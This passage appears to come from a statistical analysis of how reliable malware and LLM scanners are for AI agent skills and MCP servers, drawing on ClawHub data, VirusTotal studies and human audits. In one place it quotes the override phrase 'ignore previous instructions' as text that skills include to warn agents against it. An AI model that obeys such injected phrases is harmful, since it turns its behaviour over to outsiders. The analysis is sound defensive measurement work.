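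The same problem occurs in medicine. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* (McBurney, Kwong and colleagues, 2023) estimated cases of whooping cough from case reports, laboratory results and health administrative data. A check of the episodes that rested only on a doctor's billing code found that 91% were false. Removing that share cut the estimate for people aged one and over from 132,528 cases to 20,490.

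Dependence between the lists also biases the estimate. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that the method underestimates the total when being on one list makes a person more likely to be on the other, and overestimates it when being on one makes the other less likely. If VirusTotal and static analysis specialise in different kinds of bad skill, as Koc and colleagues believe, 39,500 would be too high even without any false alarms.

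Capture–recapture assumes no false alarms. The opposite assumption, that neither scanner misses a bad skill, fits the counts just as well:

| | No false alarms | No missed skills |
|---|---|---|
| Bad skills | 39,535 | 280 |
| VirusTotal's sensitivity | 13.2% | 100% |
| Static analysis's sensitivity | 11.2% | 100% |
| VirusTotal's specificity | 100% | 92.6% |
| Static analysis's specificity | 100% | 93.8% |

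Both columns predict the observed overlap of 586 skills and the same flag totals, and in both the scanners err independently. Yet one column has 141 times as many bad skills as the other, and the scan results give no reason to prefer either.

### Counting the unknowns

The counts from two scanners are not enough to determine how accurate each scanner is. The scanners sort skills into four groups: both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. The groups add up to a known total, so only three of the counts are independent. The five unknowns are the base rate and each scanner's sensitivity and specificity. With three equations and five unknowns, many different combinations of values fit the counts exactly. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* counts equations and unknowns the same way for two malaria tests.

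A second population can supply the missing equations. The statisticians Hui and Walter devised this method for medical tests, and *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions. The base rate must differ between the populations, the tests must perform equally well in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. The last assumption means that once a skill's true status is known, one scanner's verdict gives no further information about the other's. The chance that both scanners flag a skill is then

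P(both flag) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

where Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the base rate in that population. The other three outcomes have similar formulas. Each population supplies three independent counts, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, namely four accuracy figures and two base rates. If the base rates are equal, the second population only repeats the first and adds no information.

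Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 prompt ran on both ClawHub and Skills.sh, but the two registries may not meet the second assumption. Scripts are far more common on ClawHub, so a scanner that handles scripts better than prose would have a different sensitivity on each registry. Antivirus engines' error rates may also vary over time. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2018) estimated that Kaspersky's engine wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless files in a whole VirusTotal collection from 2015, but 40% of those from July.

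The alternative is to add a third scanner. Three scanners sort skills into eight groups, which gives seven independent counts. If the scanners are conditionally independent, there are also seven unknowns: one base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Solving the equations for ClawHub's three scanners gives figures that look reasonable. For comparison, the last column shows each scanner measured against the registry's own final verdict, counting both suspicious and malicious as bad.

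| | From the scan counts alone | Against the registry's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad skills | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| VirusTotal, sensitivity / specificity | 13.4% / 95.7% | 13.1% / 95.6% |
| Static analysis, sensitivity / specificity | 16.9% / 99.8% | 12.0% / 96.8% |
| SkillSpector, sensitivity / specificity | 80.2% / 70.7% | 74.8% / 67.3% |

The match is striking, but it doesn't confirm that 38% of the skills are bad. The model that issued the registry's verdict was given the three scan results, so its verdict is not independent of them. The calculation also assumes that a scanner is equally sensitive to every bad skill, but SkillSpector flagged a far smaller share of the malicious skills than of the suspicious ones. The malicious skills are too few to affect the totals much, so the calculation could be right about which skills need review and still give no useful information about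 malware.

The counts also cannot show whether the independence assumption is wrong. Estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven counts, so none are left to check the answer against. A second solution fits equally well, with 61.8% of skills bad and every scanner more likely to flag a harmless skill than a bad one. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* calls such solutions mirror images and notes that outside knowledge usually makes it easy to choose between them. Here, choosing the first solution means assuming that the scanners do better than chance.

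### The Dawid–Skene model and shared mistakes

With more scanners, the usual approach is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the correct diagnoses. It gives each scanner its own fixed error rates and assumes conditional independence. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes how to fit such a model by expectation maximisation, a procedure that repeats two steps. It starts with a guess at each skill's probability of being bad, perhaps the share of scanners that flagged it. From those guesses it estimates every scanner's error rates:

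estimated sensitivity = sum of the probabilities for flagged skills ÷ sum of the probabilities for all skills

It then uses the error rates to recalculate each skill's probability, giving more weight to scanners that appear more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

According to Du and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues used this procedure on malware detectors and had to add the assumptions that about half the files were malicious and that the detectors rarely raised false alarms. Du and colleagues avoided both added assumptions by starting from a majority vote and correcting its expected bias, but they still assumed fixed error rates and independence. They examined 9.4 million files that 47 engines had all scanned. Kaspersky's estimated false-positive rate was 5.8% when they used four popular engines and 18.7% when they used all 47.

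Du and colleagues treat the larger panel's figure as the truth and advise using as many engines as possible. That advice is sound if the engines make errors independently. If they don't, the higher figure could mean that Kaspersky recognised malware that most of the other engines missed, because the method takes its starting labels from the majority. Du and colleagues also calculate that the vote of all 47 engines was essentially always correct, but this calculation also assumes independence, so it can't test that assumption.

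Shared signatures break that assumption. Suppose two engines use the same signature list and always return the same verdict, while a third works independently. The model is fitted by finding a hidden division of the files that explains the agreement between engines, and dividing the files by the two engines' shared verdict explains their agreement perfectly. One solution therefore gives both engines 100% sensitivity and specificity, however poor the list is, and counts every disagreement as an error by the third. Du and colleagues dropped two engines because their vendors had others in the panel, but engines from different vendors may share signatures too.

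Scanners that use language models have a similar problem. If two run on the same model, or on models with similar training, the same reassuring sentence in a skill may mislead both. Scanners' results can also be dependent even if the scanners share no technology. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe a case is. Likewise, crude malware is easier for any scanner to catch than a well-hidden attack, so scanners will tend to succeed and fail on the same skills.

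*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of wrongly assuming that tests err independently. The study simulated five tests on 500 patients, 1,000 times over. In one scenario, four of the tests were dependent among infected patients, while the fifth was independent and correctly cleared 99% of healthy ones. A model that assumed all five were independent underestimated the fifth test's specificity because, as with the copied signatures, it counted the others' shared errors against the independent test. The model's 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value only 8.3% of the time, instead of about 95%.

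If we allow for dependence between scanners, there are again too few counts to determine the unknowns. For three scanners, fully describing how their verdicts combine takes seven numbers for bad skills, seven for harmless ones and one for the base rate. That makes 15 unknowns for seven counts, and adding scanners widens the gap. Without any limit on dependence, the counts fit every base rate from 0 to 100%.

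Researchers can allow for dependence between only some pairs of tests, but they have to know which pairs. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, report that poor statistical fit does not reliably show which tests depend on each other. They tried including every pair while shrinking small effects towards zero. This worked reasonably well when the dependence was confined to either sick or healthy patients, but the calculations often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex.

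A broken assumption sometimes produces an impossible answer, such as a sensitivity above 100%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes using such answers as a warning. Majority voting never gives this warning because its estimates always look plausible. All seven values in the ClawHub solution lie between 0 and 100%, but this is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because wrong values can also fall within that range.

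### If the scanners answer different questions

All of these results assume that the scanners check for the same thing, which is doubtful on ClawHub because the scanners differ in scope. If a pass and a flag on the same skill can both be correct, there may be no scanner errors in the 23,702 splits.

The 12.7% minimum still applies to anyone who reads the verdicts as answers to one question. Suppose a user wants to know whether a skill is safe to install, and takes every pass as a yes and every flag as a no. On each of the 23,702 skills, at least one scanner gives that user the wrong answer, though the fault may lie with how the user reads the verdicts.

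The minimum average error rate is very different if the question is only whether a skill is malicious, with a suspicious rating counted as a no. VirusTotal rates 210 skills as malicious and the language-model scanner rates one, so they disagree on at least 209. Their average error rate is therefore at least 0.17%. This low minimum doesn't rule out a serious failure, because the language-model scanner could have missed all but one of 210 truly malicious skills.

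The alarm also supports a limited conclusion. VirusTotal and SkillSpector cannot both exceed 56.2% sensitivity and specificity on the same question, but each could do so on its own question. If tests on labelled skills showed that both scanners reached 80% on both measures for the questions they were built to answer, and would do so across this registry, the same arithmetic would prove that the questions differ.

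If the scanners are counting different things, the Hui–Walter and Dawid–Skene estimates would not measure accuracy. The hidden group they find would be the skills that tend to attract flags, perhaps because they contain more code or use more outside services. VirusTotal's 13.4% would be the share of that group it flags, which could be low even if VirusTotal caught all the malware. The capture–recapture figure would be meaningless because there would be no single population to estimate.

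## Verdicts that change when the same scanner is asked again

Low overlap between two scanners is hard to interpret because they may check for different things. But if one scanner checks the same file twice for the same thing, any change of verdict must come from the scanner or the service that runs it.

### Antivirus verdicts over a year

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, chose 14,423 Windows programs that users had first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every program daily until 30 September 2019 and collected about 342 million verdicts from 65 engines.

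The verdicts changed 2,571,809 times, or about once in every 133 daily verdicts. A change was rare for one engine on one day, but the study covered 65 engines over a year. Every program that any engine flagged on the first day had at least one change later. Only 1,352 programs (9%) had no changes, and every engine passed those throughout. Waiting for the verdicts to settle did not help much, since only 9.4% of the programs kept the same verdict from every engine after day 50 until the end of the study.

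In 68% of the changes, an engine switched its verdict one day and switched back the next. Three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) produced 35% of all changes.

To find the causes, Zhu and colleagues compared each engine's update date and version number before and after its verdict changed. Engine updates preceded 67% of the changes. Another 3% probably arose because VirusTotal runs copies of each engine on many machines and does not update them all at once. On day 175, for example, a newer copy of CrowdStrike's engine apparently scanned thousands of programs, and an older copy scanned them again the next day. In 15% of cases neither the date nor the version had changed, and the researchers could not explain the new verdict. The remaining 15% lacked the necessary data.

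Verdicts also depend on where an engine runs. Zhu and colleagues installed the desktop products of 36 vendors and scanned files they had prepared themselves, so they knew which were malicious. On two sets of disguised ransomware, a vendor's desktop product and its VirusTotal engine disagreed on 25% and 29% of the files on average. Most vendors' VirusTotal engines caught more malware, and most desktop products had higher precision. A vendor's desktop product may therefore flag a file that its VirusTotal engine passed.

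### How many flags make a verdict

Most researchers who use VirusTotal reduce its results to a single verdict by counting flags. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 115 papers, of which 93 explained their method. In 50 of those, one flag was enough to call a file malicious. And 104 of the 115 papers relied on a single scan. The year of daily scans shows how risky that combination is:

| Flags needed to call a file malicious | Files whose overall verdict changed at least once |
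|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

The overall verdict changes only when the number of flags crosses the threshold. Many files have no flags, so with a threshold of one, a single engine's one-day error is enough to change the verdict. A threshold of 40 probably falls within the usual range of counts for well-known malware, so small changes in the count can also change the verdict there. The share of unstable files stayed below 10% at every threshold from 2 to 31.

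### Engines that change together

Counting how many engines flag a file treats their verdicts as independent. Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the engines' verdict histories on each file. They divided each history into weeks and recorded how often the verdict changed in each direction and how long it stayed the same. Two engines scored as similar only if their verdicts changed at about the same time; changing the same number of times was not enough.

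Sixteen of the 65 engines fell into five tight groups. The largest contained GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. Any two of these had almost identical verdict histories on about 98% of the files. Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines formed another group. The other three groups were pairs with an obvious connection, including Avast and AVG, which had merged, and ZoneAlarm and Kaspersky, whose engine ZoneAlarm uses. Two engines can easily have near-identical histories on files that neither ever flags, but the other 49 engines formed no group by the same standard.

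Zhu and colleagues also looked for leaders and followers by counting how often one engine adopted a verdict within a week after another engine did. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit often followed others. This doesn't prove that they copied other engines, because two engines may react at different speeds to the same outside blocklist. The roles also depend on the type of file. When the researchers repeated the measurement on 2,071 Android apps, the same four engines tended to lead.

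These groups are direct evidence against the independence assumption behind the Dawid–Skene estimates of engine accuracy. They also weaken any rule that counts flags, because six flags from the largest group may be one detection reported six times. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving such engines less weight.

### A threshold that stopped working

The right threshold can change even if the files do not. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, describe an Android app that other researchers had published as an example of a harmless app. VirusTotal had last scanned it in 2013, when no engine flagged it. A new scan in 2018 produced 17 flags, and another in April 2019 produced 10. By then the app was malicious under a rule that requires one flag and harmless under a rule that requires half the engines to flag it.

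Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, measured how well different thresholds matched manual analysis. VirusTotal repeatedly scanned 100 apps from 2019, ten of them malicious, between July and November of that year. On 27 September, thresholds of three, four and five flags each caught eight of the ten malicious apps. Six weeks later, a threshold of three caught seven, while four and five each caught six. For the threshold of four, the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of accuracy on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

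The main cause was a change in which engines VirusTotal included in its reports. In September, five engines flagged one malicious app. By November, its report no longer included three of them, ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus, and the count had fallen to three despite a new flag from Cyren. Another app's count fell from six to one because its report lost the same three engines and Yandex, and Cyren withdrew its flag. Over the same six weeks, VirusTotal added Ikarus or Fortinet to the reports of other apps. Salem could not find out why the included engines changed.

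Two apps account for the whole drop in the score, so its size is very uncertain. Older malicious apps typically had 15 to 20 flags, so losing a few engines hardly affected their verdicts. The problem is most serious for new malware, which few engines recognise at first.

Salem recommends recalculating the best threshold each time by scanning a set of recent apps whose true status is known. *Maat* trains a classifier on VirusTotal reports, and Salem and colleagues found it less sensitive to changes in the engines than a fixed threshold. Zhu and colleagues suggest scanning a file on three consecutive days to identify one-day errors. They also favour thresholds between 2 and 15, unless the harmless files have disguised code.

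MH-1M, the 2025 collection of Android apps, still uses a fixed threshold of four flags. That is within the range that worked best in 2019, but all four flags could come from related engines. In the Android measurements by Zhu and colleagues, GData, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan still formed a tight group. Such grouping can also hide malware. Salem found that VirusTotal's BitDefender engine, apparently an old version built for Windows, caught none of the malicious apps in two hand-checked sets, while BitDefender's own Android product caught 56.5% of them in one set and 20% in the other. If the other four engines made the same mistake, the group's five passes on a malicious app reflected a single failure.

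### VirusTotal's flags on ClawHub, March to May 2026

Differences in counting explain part of the fall in VirusTotal's flag rate on ClawHub, from 36.2% in March 2026 to 7.75% at the end of May. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 16,755 skills and calculated the rate from the 12,213 that had a VirusTotal result. For May, Koc and colleagues counted missing results as passes, a method that would have given a March rate of 26.4%. Leaving out missing results in both months is a better comparison, and it raises the May rate only to about 7.9%. Holzbauer and colleagues also report results only as pass or fail. If "fail" included anything besides suspicious and malicious, the March rate is too high for this comparison.

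The May rate itself looks solid. In Xiong and Zhang's separate collection from 22 June, VirusTotal flagged 4,853 of 61,990 skills, or 7.8%.

Xiong and Zhang's data also make it possible to estimate the effect of new skills and removals. They reconstructed the registry as it stood on 20 March, when it had 33,399 skills. Of these, 31,031 were still listed in June and 2,368 had disappeared. Suppose VirusTotal's March rate applied to the whole registry at that date:

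| | Skills |
|---|---|
| Flagged in March, at 36.2% of 33,399 | 12,090 |
| Still listed, if every skill that disappeared had a flag | 9,722 |
| All VirusTotal flags at the end of May | 5,225 |
| Skills that must have lost their flag | at least 4,497 |

The last figure is a minimum because it assumes that VirusTotal flagged no new skills. On these assumptions, new skills and removals cannot explain the fall, so thousands of skills already on the registry must have changed from flagged to passed.

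The 36.2% figure is the weak point because it is based on just over a third of the skills listed on 20 March. If VirusTotal would have flagged less than about 15% of the others, removals and new skills could account for the whole change. Some authors may also have changed their skills, in which case the old and new verdicts would be for different files.

OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 41.9% of skills in March. At the end of May, the registry's final verdict, which also comes from a language model, was suspicious or malicious for 38.1%. The two results may come from different systems, but an influx of much safer skills should have lowered OpenClaw's rate as well as VirusTotal's, and only VirusTotal's fell sharply.

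Therefore, either VirusTotal's analysis or the way ClawHub converts it into a status probably changed. A new model or prompt for VirusTotal's Code Insight, for example, could change thousands of statuses at once. We can't tell from the published totals which change occurred. Comparing the March and May results for skills whose files had not changed would show how many verdicts changed, and the stored engine detections might show why.

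### Running a language-model scanner twice

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) provides a rare measurement of how much a language-model scanner's verdicts vary between runs. Its scanners read transcripts of AI agents taking tests and look for flaws that would make the results invalid; they don't check skills. One scanner, for example, checks whether an agent had access to the answers and scores each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects the result).

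Ordinary kappa would treat a 0 and a 1 as just as far apart as a 0 and a 3. Mohl and colleagues used quadratic-weighted kappa, which gives each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the difference. A gap of one point costs 1, two points cost 4 and three points cost 9. The formula compares the total penalty with the total that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

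In an invented example, two runs score the same 100 transcripts. They agree on 80, differ by one point on 16 and differ by three points on 4. Squaring the differences gives a total penalty of 16 × 1 + 4 × 9 = 52. If chance would produce a penalty of 200, weighted kappa is 1 − 52 ÷ 200, or 0.74. The four large disagreements account for more than two thirds of the penalty.

Mohl and colleagues obtained that same value, 0.74, when they ran the answer-access scanner more than once with GPT-5.4. On the transcripts they used to develop the scanner, weighted kappa between its scores and those of human graders was 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

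Random variation alone would not easily produce a gap that large. Quadratic-weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation. If the scanner and the graders applied the same standard and differed only through random error, their expected agreement would be about

√(scanner's repeatability × graders' repeatability)

This gives √0.74, or 0.86, if the graders are perfectly repeatable, and 0.74 if they vary as much as the scanner. The result would fall to 0.50 only if the graders' repeatability were about 0.34. Human inconsistency may explain part of the gap, since Mohl and colleagues report that graders often had reasonable disagreements, but only severe inconsistency could explain all of it.

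The two models also agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with people, and clearly less than GPT-5.4 agreed with itself across repeated runs. Their disagreements followed patterns. In one benchmark, an agent helps a simulated customer of an online shop. When the customer mentioned an order number, GPT-5.4 treated it as a leaked answer and scored the transcript 3, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader scored it 0. In another, setting up the software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported setup difficulties as faults in the test. Running GPT-5.4 again would probably repeat such mistakes, because they come from misunderstanding the task.

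Agreement between different models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On 266 of the 298 transcripts, both models agreed on whether there was a clear violation. Human graders found 24 violations among those 266, and both models missed 12 of them.

The figure of 0.74 is only a rough guide. Mohl and colleagues say they did not test repeat runs rigorously, and the figure covers one model doing one task. They had also adjusted the scanner's instructions using the same transcripts, which could have raised its agreement with people. On new transcripts, agreement with people on answer access was 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.57 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the people grading these transcripts could see the scanners' output.

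### Consistent and wrong

Repeat scans put an upper limit on how far to trust a scanner. As with two different scanners that answer one question, disagreement on a share d of the files means that the average accuracy of the two runs is at most

1 − d ÷ 2

If a scanner changes its verdict on 10% of files when it scans them a second time, its average accuracy across the two scans cannot exceed 95%, because at least one of the two verdicts on each of those files is wrong. This limit applies only if the files and the meaning of a flag stay the same between scans, and it is uncertain whether they did for ClawHub between March and May.

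A changed verdict can also correct an earlier mistake. Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of 120 ransomware samples and tested engines on them. The engines were more accurate on the last day than on the first.

A scanner that gives consistent verdicts can still be very inaccurate. Avast-Mobile was the only engine whose verdicts never changed during the year of daily scans, and it passed every file. False alarms can also persist. Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of harmless programs, as software companies do to protect their products, and submitted 80 of these files. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%. The false-positive rates were similar three months later, so another scan would usually have repeated the error.

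Salem describes the opposite failure, a wrong verdict that stayed the same. A student on a practical course had turned K9 Mail, an open-source email app, into ransomware. No engine on VirusTotal flagged it in three years of repeated scans.

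## Human reviewers' judgments on scanned artifacts

Repeat scans can prove that a scanner makes mistakes, but somebody has to examine the artifacts to find out which of its verdicts are right. The few researchers who have checked flagged skills reached very different results. In one study, human reviewers agreed with about two thirds of a scanner's flags. In another, only about one in 200 flagged skills still looked suspicious after a check.

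### An audit of 180 ClawHub skills

Xiong and Zhang added a human audit to their study of ClawHub, sampling 180 of 276 eligible skills. Two reviewers judged the skills without seeing the scanners' reports, and their labels, after adjudication, became the reference standard. Xiong and Zhang weighted each sampled skill by the number of eligible skills it represented in its group. If a group had 30 eligible skills and the reviewers read 10 of them, each of those 10 counted three times.

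A flag means that the reviewers thought a skill needed further attention, not that they found it malicious. Xiong and Zhang say the labels depend on how serious a concern had to be before the reviewers would escalate it. They also disclose that the audit departed from its protocol in places, and they kept all the original labels.

The scanners' results against this standard, with 95% intervals in brackets, were:

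| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LLM scanner" | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) |

The three rates for a scanner are enough to work out the base rate b, the share of the pool that the reviewers flagged:

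precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)] × [b ÷ (1 − b)]

Every row of the table gives the same answer, 38.8%, or about 107 of the 276 skills. The counts for each scanner follow from that:

| Scanner | Flags in the pool | Reviewers agreed | Reviewers' flags that the scanner missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "LLM scanner" | 97 | 65 | 42 |
| Static analysis | 31 | 23 | 84 |
| VirusTotal | 53 | 27 | 80 |

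VirusTotal did little better than chance. Flagging skills from the pool at random would have given a precision of 38.8%, and the interval for VirusTotal's precision starts at 38.9%. Its verdicts matched the reviewers' on 61.5% of the pool, while a program that passed every skill would have matched them on 61.2%. These figures are weak evidence of how well VirusTotal finds malware, because the reviewers also flagged concerns that no antivirus engine looks for.

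The reviewers flagged 24.16% of the skills that all three scanners had passed, again by weight. The scanners raised 181 flags in total, so at least 95 skills had none, and 24.16% of 95 is about 23. The LLM scanner caught 65 of the 107 skills that worried the reviewers, so all three scanners missed at most 42. The number they all missed is therefore between 23 and 42, and no way of combining their verdicts could have identified those skills.

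Xiong and Zhang point out that these rates apply only to the pool, and their data show that the rates can't hold for the whole registry. VirusTotal flagged 15.5% of the pool's harmless skills and a larger share of the others. At those rates, it would have flagged more than 15.5% of all skills on ClawHub, but it flagged only 7.8%. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because even the low end of the interval puts false alarms at 12.3% of harmless skills. Applying the 24.16% to the 37,842 skills that no scanner flagged, and concluding that about 9,100 of them need attention, would be equally unsafe.

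### What the "LLM scanner" is

Two ClawHub products use a language model and could be the audit's LLM scanner. One is SkillSpector, and the other is ClawScan, which issues the registry's final verdict. The evidence points to ClawScan:

- The LLM scanner rated one skill malicious. In the data from Koc and colleagues, SkillSpector rates skills only clean or suspicious, while ClawScan can also rate them malicious.
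- The LLM scanner flagged 36.9% of skills in June. Three weeks earlier, ClawScan had flagged 38.1% and SkillSpector 48.7%.
- OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the guide to retrieving ClawHub's data, describes the scanner details for a skill version as "VirusTotal + LLM". It lists SkillSpector under its own name elsewhere.

The malicious ratings fit less well, since ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious in May and the LLM scanner rated only one malicious in June. ClawHub may have removed the others or recorded their status in a different field. SkillSpector would be a worse match because it had no malicious rating.

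If the LLM scanner is ClawScan, the audit did not test SkillSpector, so its results can't be used to judge SkillSpector. The comparison with VirusTotal and static analysis would also be uneven, because ClawScan's model receives the other scanners' results before it produces a verdict. Its sensitivity of 61% would therefore depend partly on those results.

ClawScan also applies a test close to the one a careful reviewer would use. According to OpenClaw, the main test is whether a skill's description, requested authority and content match what users would reasonably expect. Powerful behaviour is acceptable if it is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". VirusTotal's engines have no such test, so ClawScan's lead may come partly from using criteria closer to the reviewers' own.

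With this identification, the audit becomes a human check of the silver labels in ClawHub's public dataset. ClawScan flagged 97 skills in the pool and the reviewers flagged 107, but both flagged only 65 of the same skills. Cohen's kappa between them is 0.43, far higher than the kappas between ClawHub's scanners. Even so, researchers who treat ClawScan's verdicts as correct would mislabel about a quarter of the skills in this pool by the reviewers' standard.

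### Flagged skills and their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues checked flagged skills against the software projects they belong to. A command that deletes files may look alarming by itself but make sense in a project for managing backups.

The researchers started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 prompt flagged as serious, which gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They left out ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to examine, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. From the rest, they drew 3,000 pairs at random and could copy the repositories for 2,887.

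The researchers then used a language model to check whether each skill and its repository dealt with the same subject and had similar code, whether the README file (the project's introduction) supported the skill, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. To limit costs, they gave the model at most 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files.

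Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners can greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure of 0.52% depends on a narrow definition. It counts only the 15 cases where the skill fits the repository, the repository appears suspicious, and the project is not a security tool. This excludes harmful skills added to legitimate projects. It also excludes skills that have little to do with their repositories, although such a mismatch could be a warning sign. The researchers combined the model's assessment with the repository's age, activity and popularity into a score out of 100, and 121 pairs scored below 40. They describe these as weakly linked to their repositories or immature, but do not count them as suspicious on that basis.

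About 72% of the skills matched their projects at least moderately in subject, but only 38.5% did so in code. An attacker could easily write a README on the right subject. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make a repository look harmless and hide the malicious behaviour elsewhere.

Two researchers independently reviewed 20 randomly chosen repositories from the flagged set, of which 18 were still available, and both judged all 18 benign. This sample is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.52%. If 15% of the repositories were suspicious, a random 18 would still all be benign about one time in twenty. The human review makes it unlikely that most of the flags were justified, but there could still be hundreds of suspicious cases among the 2,887.

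The small firm Workloft also found many false alarms when it reviewed its own tools (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). It ran SkillSpector without its language-model stage on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read all 276 findings of High or Critical severity (a different set from the audit's 276). None was malicious, seven were accurate, and 269 were false positives. Many of the false positives came from documentation, test files and skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against obeying it.

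Three of the seven accurate findings were not problems, because they concerned settings that the firm keeps broad on purpose. The other four concerned two older skills with instructions for the agent to read a credentials file. The firm had written or installed many of these tools itself, so its collection probably contained less malware than a public registry. It also counted findings rather than skills, and excluded 5,174 further hits from a single rule. Its 2.5% therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly 87% precision that NVIDIA reports for SkillSpector with the language-model stage on.

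### Which kinds of finding hold up

A scanner's rules can differ widely in precision, and an average doesn't show those differences. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured them for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language-model applications to reach outside tools. A server might let an agent query a database or send email, and anyone can publish one in the protocol's public registry. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns and got 4,719 findings.

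To see how many findings were real, Kraishan labelled 42 of each of seven types by hand, 294 in all, with no more than one per server. Kraishan labelled them in mixed order so that a gradual change in standards would not affect one type more than another. Another 120 labels went to files in which the scanner had found nothing, for a total of 414. Cases that could not be decided counted as false positives.

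| Type of finding | Real problems out of 42 | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 39 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.98 |
| Caller's credential passed to another service | 33 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Unchecked outbound request | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 0.25–0.53 |
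| Excessive authority | 10 | 0.24 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.31 |
| All types | 165 of 294 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |

Precision was high for problems that can be identified from the text alone. For example, pattern matching can show whether a file listing a server's dependencies fixes the version of a package. Command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run commands of their choosing, depends on what happens to a value later. A line that builds a command from a piece of text is dangerous if an outsider can control the text and harmless if the programmer wrote it, but the line may look the same in both cases.

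The pooled precision of 0.56 gives each type of problem equal weight. Weighting each type by the number of servers that had it raises the average to about 0.68, mainly because unauthenticated network access accounts for more than half of the total. Correcting for precision lowers the share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. The share with unauthenticated network access falls proportionally less, from 9.57% to 6.83%.

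Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem. Kraishan describes this miss rate of 1.7% as small, but the scanner found nothing in at least 244,000 of the 248,817 files it read. If the 120 were typical, about 4,100 of those unflagged files contain a problem that the scanner missed, compared with roughly 3,000 real problems among its findings. The estimate rests on two cases, and its interval runs from about 1,200 to 14,400 files. Still, it shows why the sensitivity of 94% or more that Kraishan reports for each type holds only within the labelled sample, where flagged files are heavily over-represented.

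### Different definitions of a bad skill

In the audit, 67% of ClawScan's flags held up on a second look, compared with 0.52% of flags in the repository check. The audit could both clear flagged skills and find ones the scanners had missed. The repository check could also clear skills, but it could not find missed ones because it examined only flagged skills.

The gap in surviving flags comes largely from what each study counted as bad. The audit's reviewers asked whether a skill raised a concern worth escalating, while the repository check tested whether the surrounding project looked malicious. For example, a reviewer could reasonably flag the Roku skill on ClawHub because it accepts commands through channels that it does not properly disclose. The skill would probably pass a repository check, because the project is genuine and does what it claims.

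ClawHub's verdicts suggest how much the definition matters. In May, ClawScan rated 25,710 skills suspicious or malicious, but it rated only 206 of those (0.8%) malicious. If the audit's reviewers had flagged only malicious skills, they might have upheld a share of flags closer to 0.8% than to 67%. That would be in line with the repository check, although the comparison relies on ClawScan's own judgment of what is malicious.

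Other differences probably contributed. The audit covered skills from ClawHub, which contain scripts much more often than the skills from other sources in the repository check. People made the judgments in the audit, while a language model that saw only part of each project made nearly all of them in the repository check. Neither study had its reviewers apply the other's definition to the same skills, which would show how much each difference matters.

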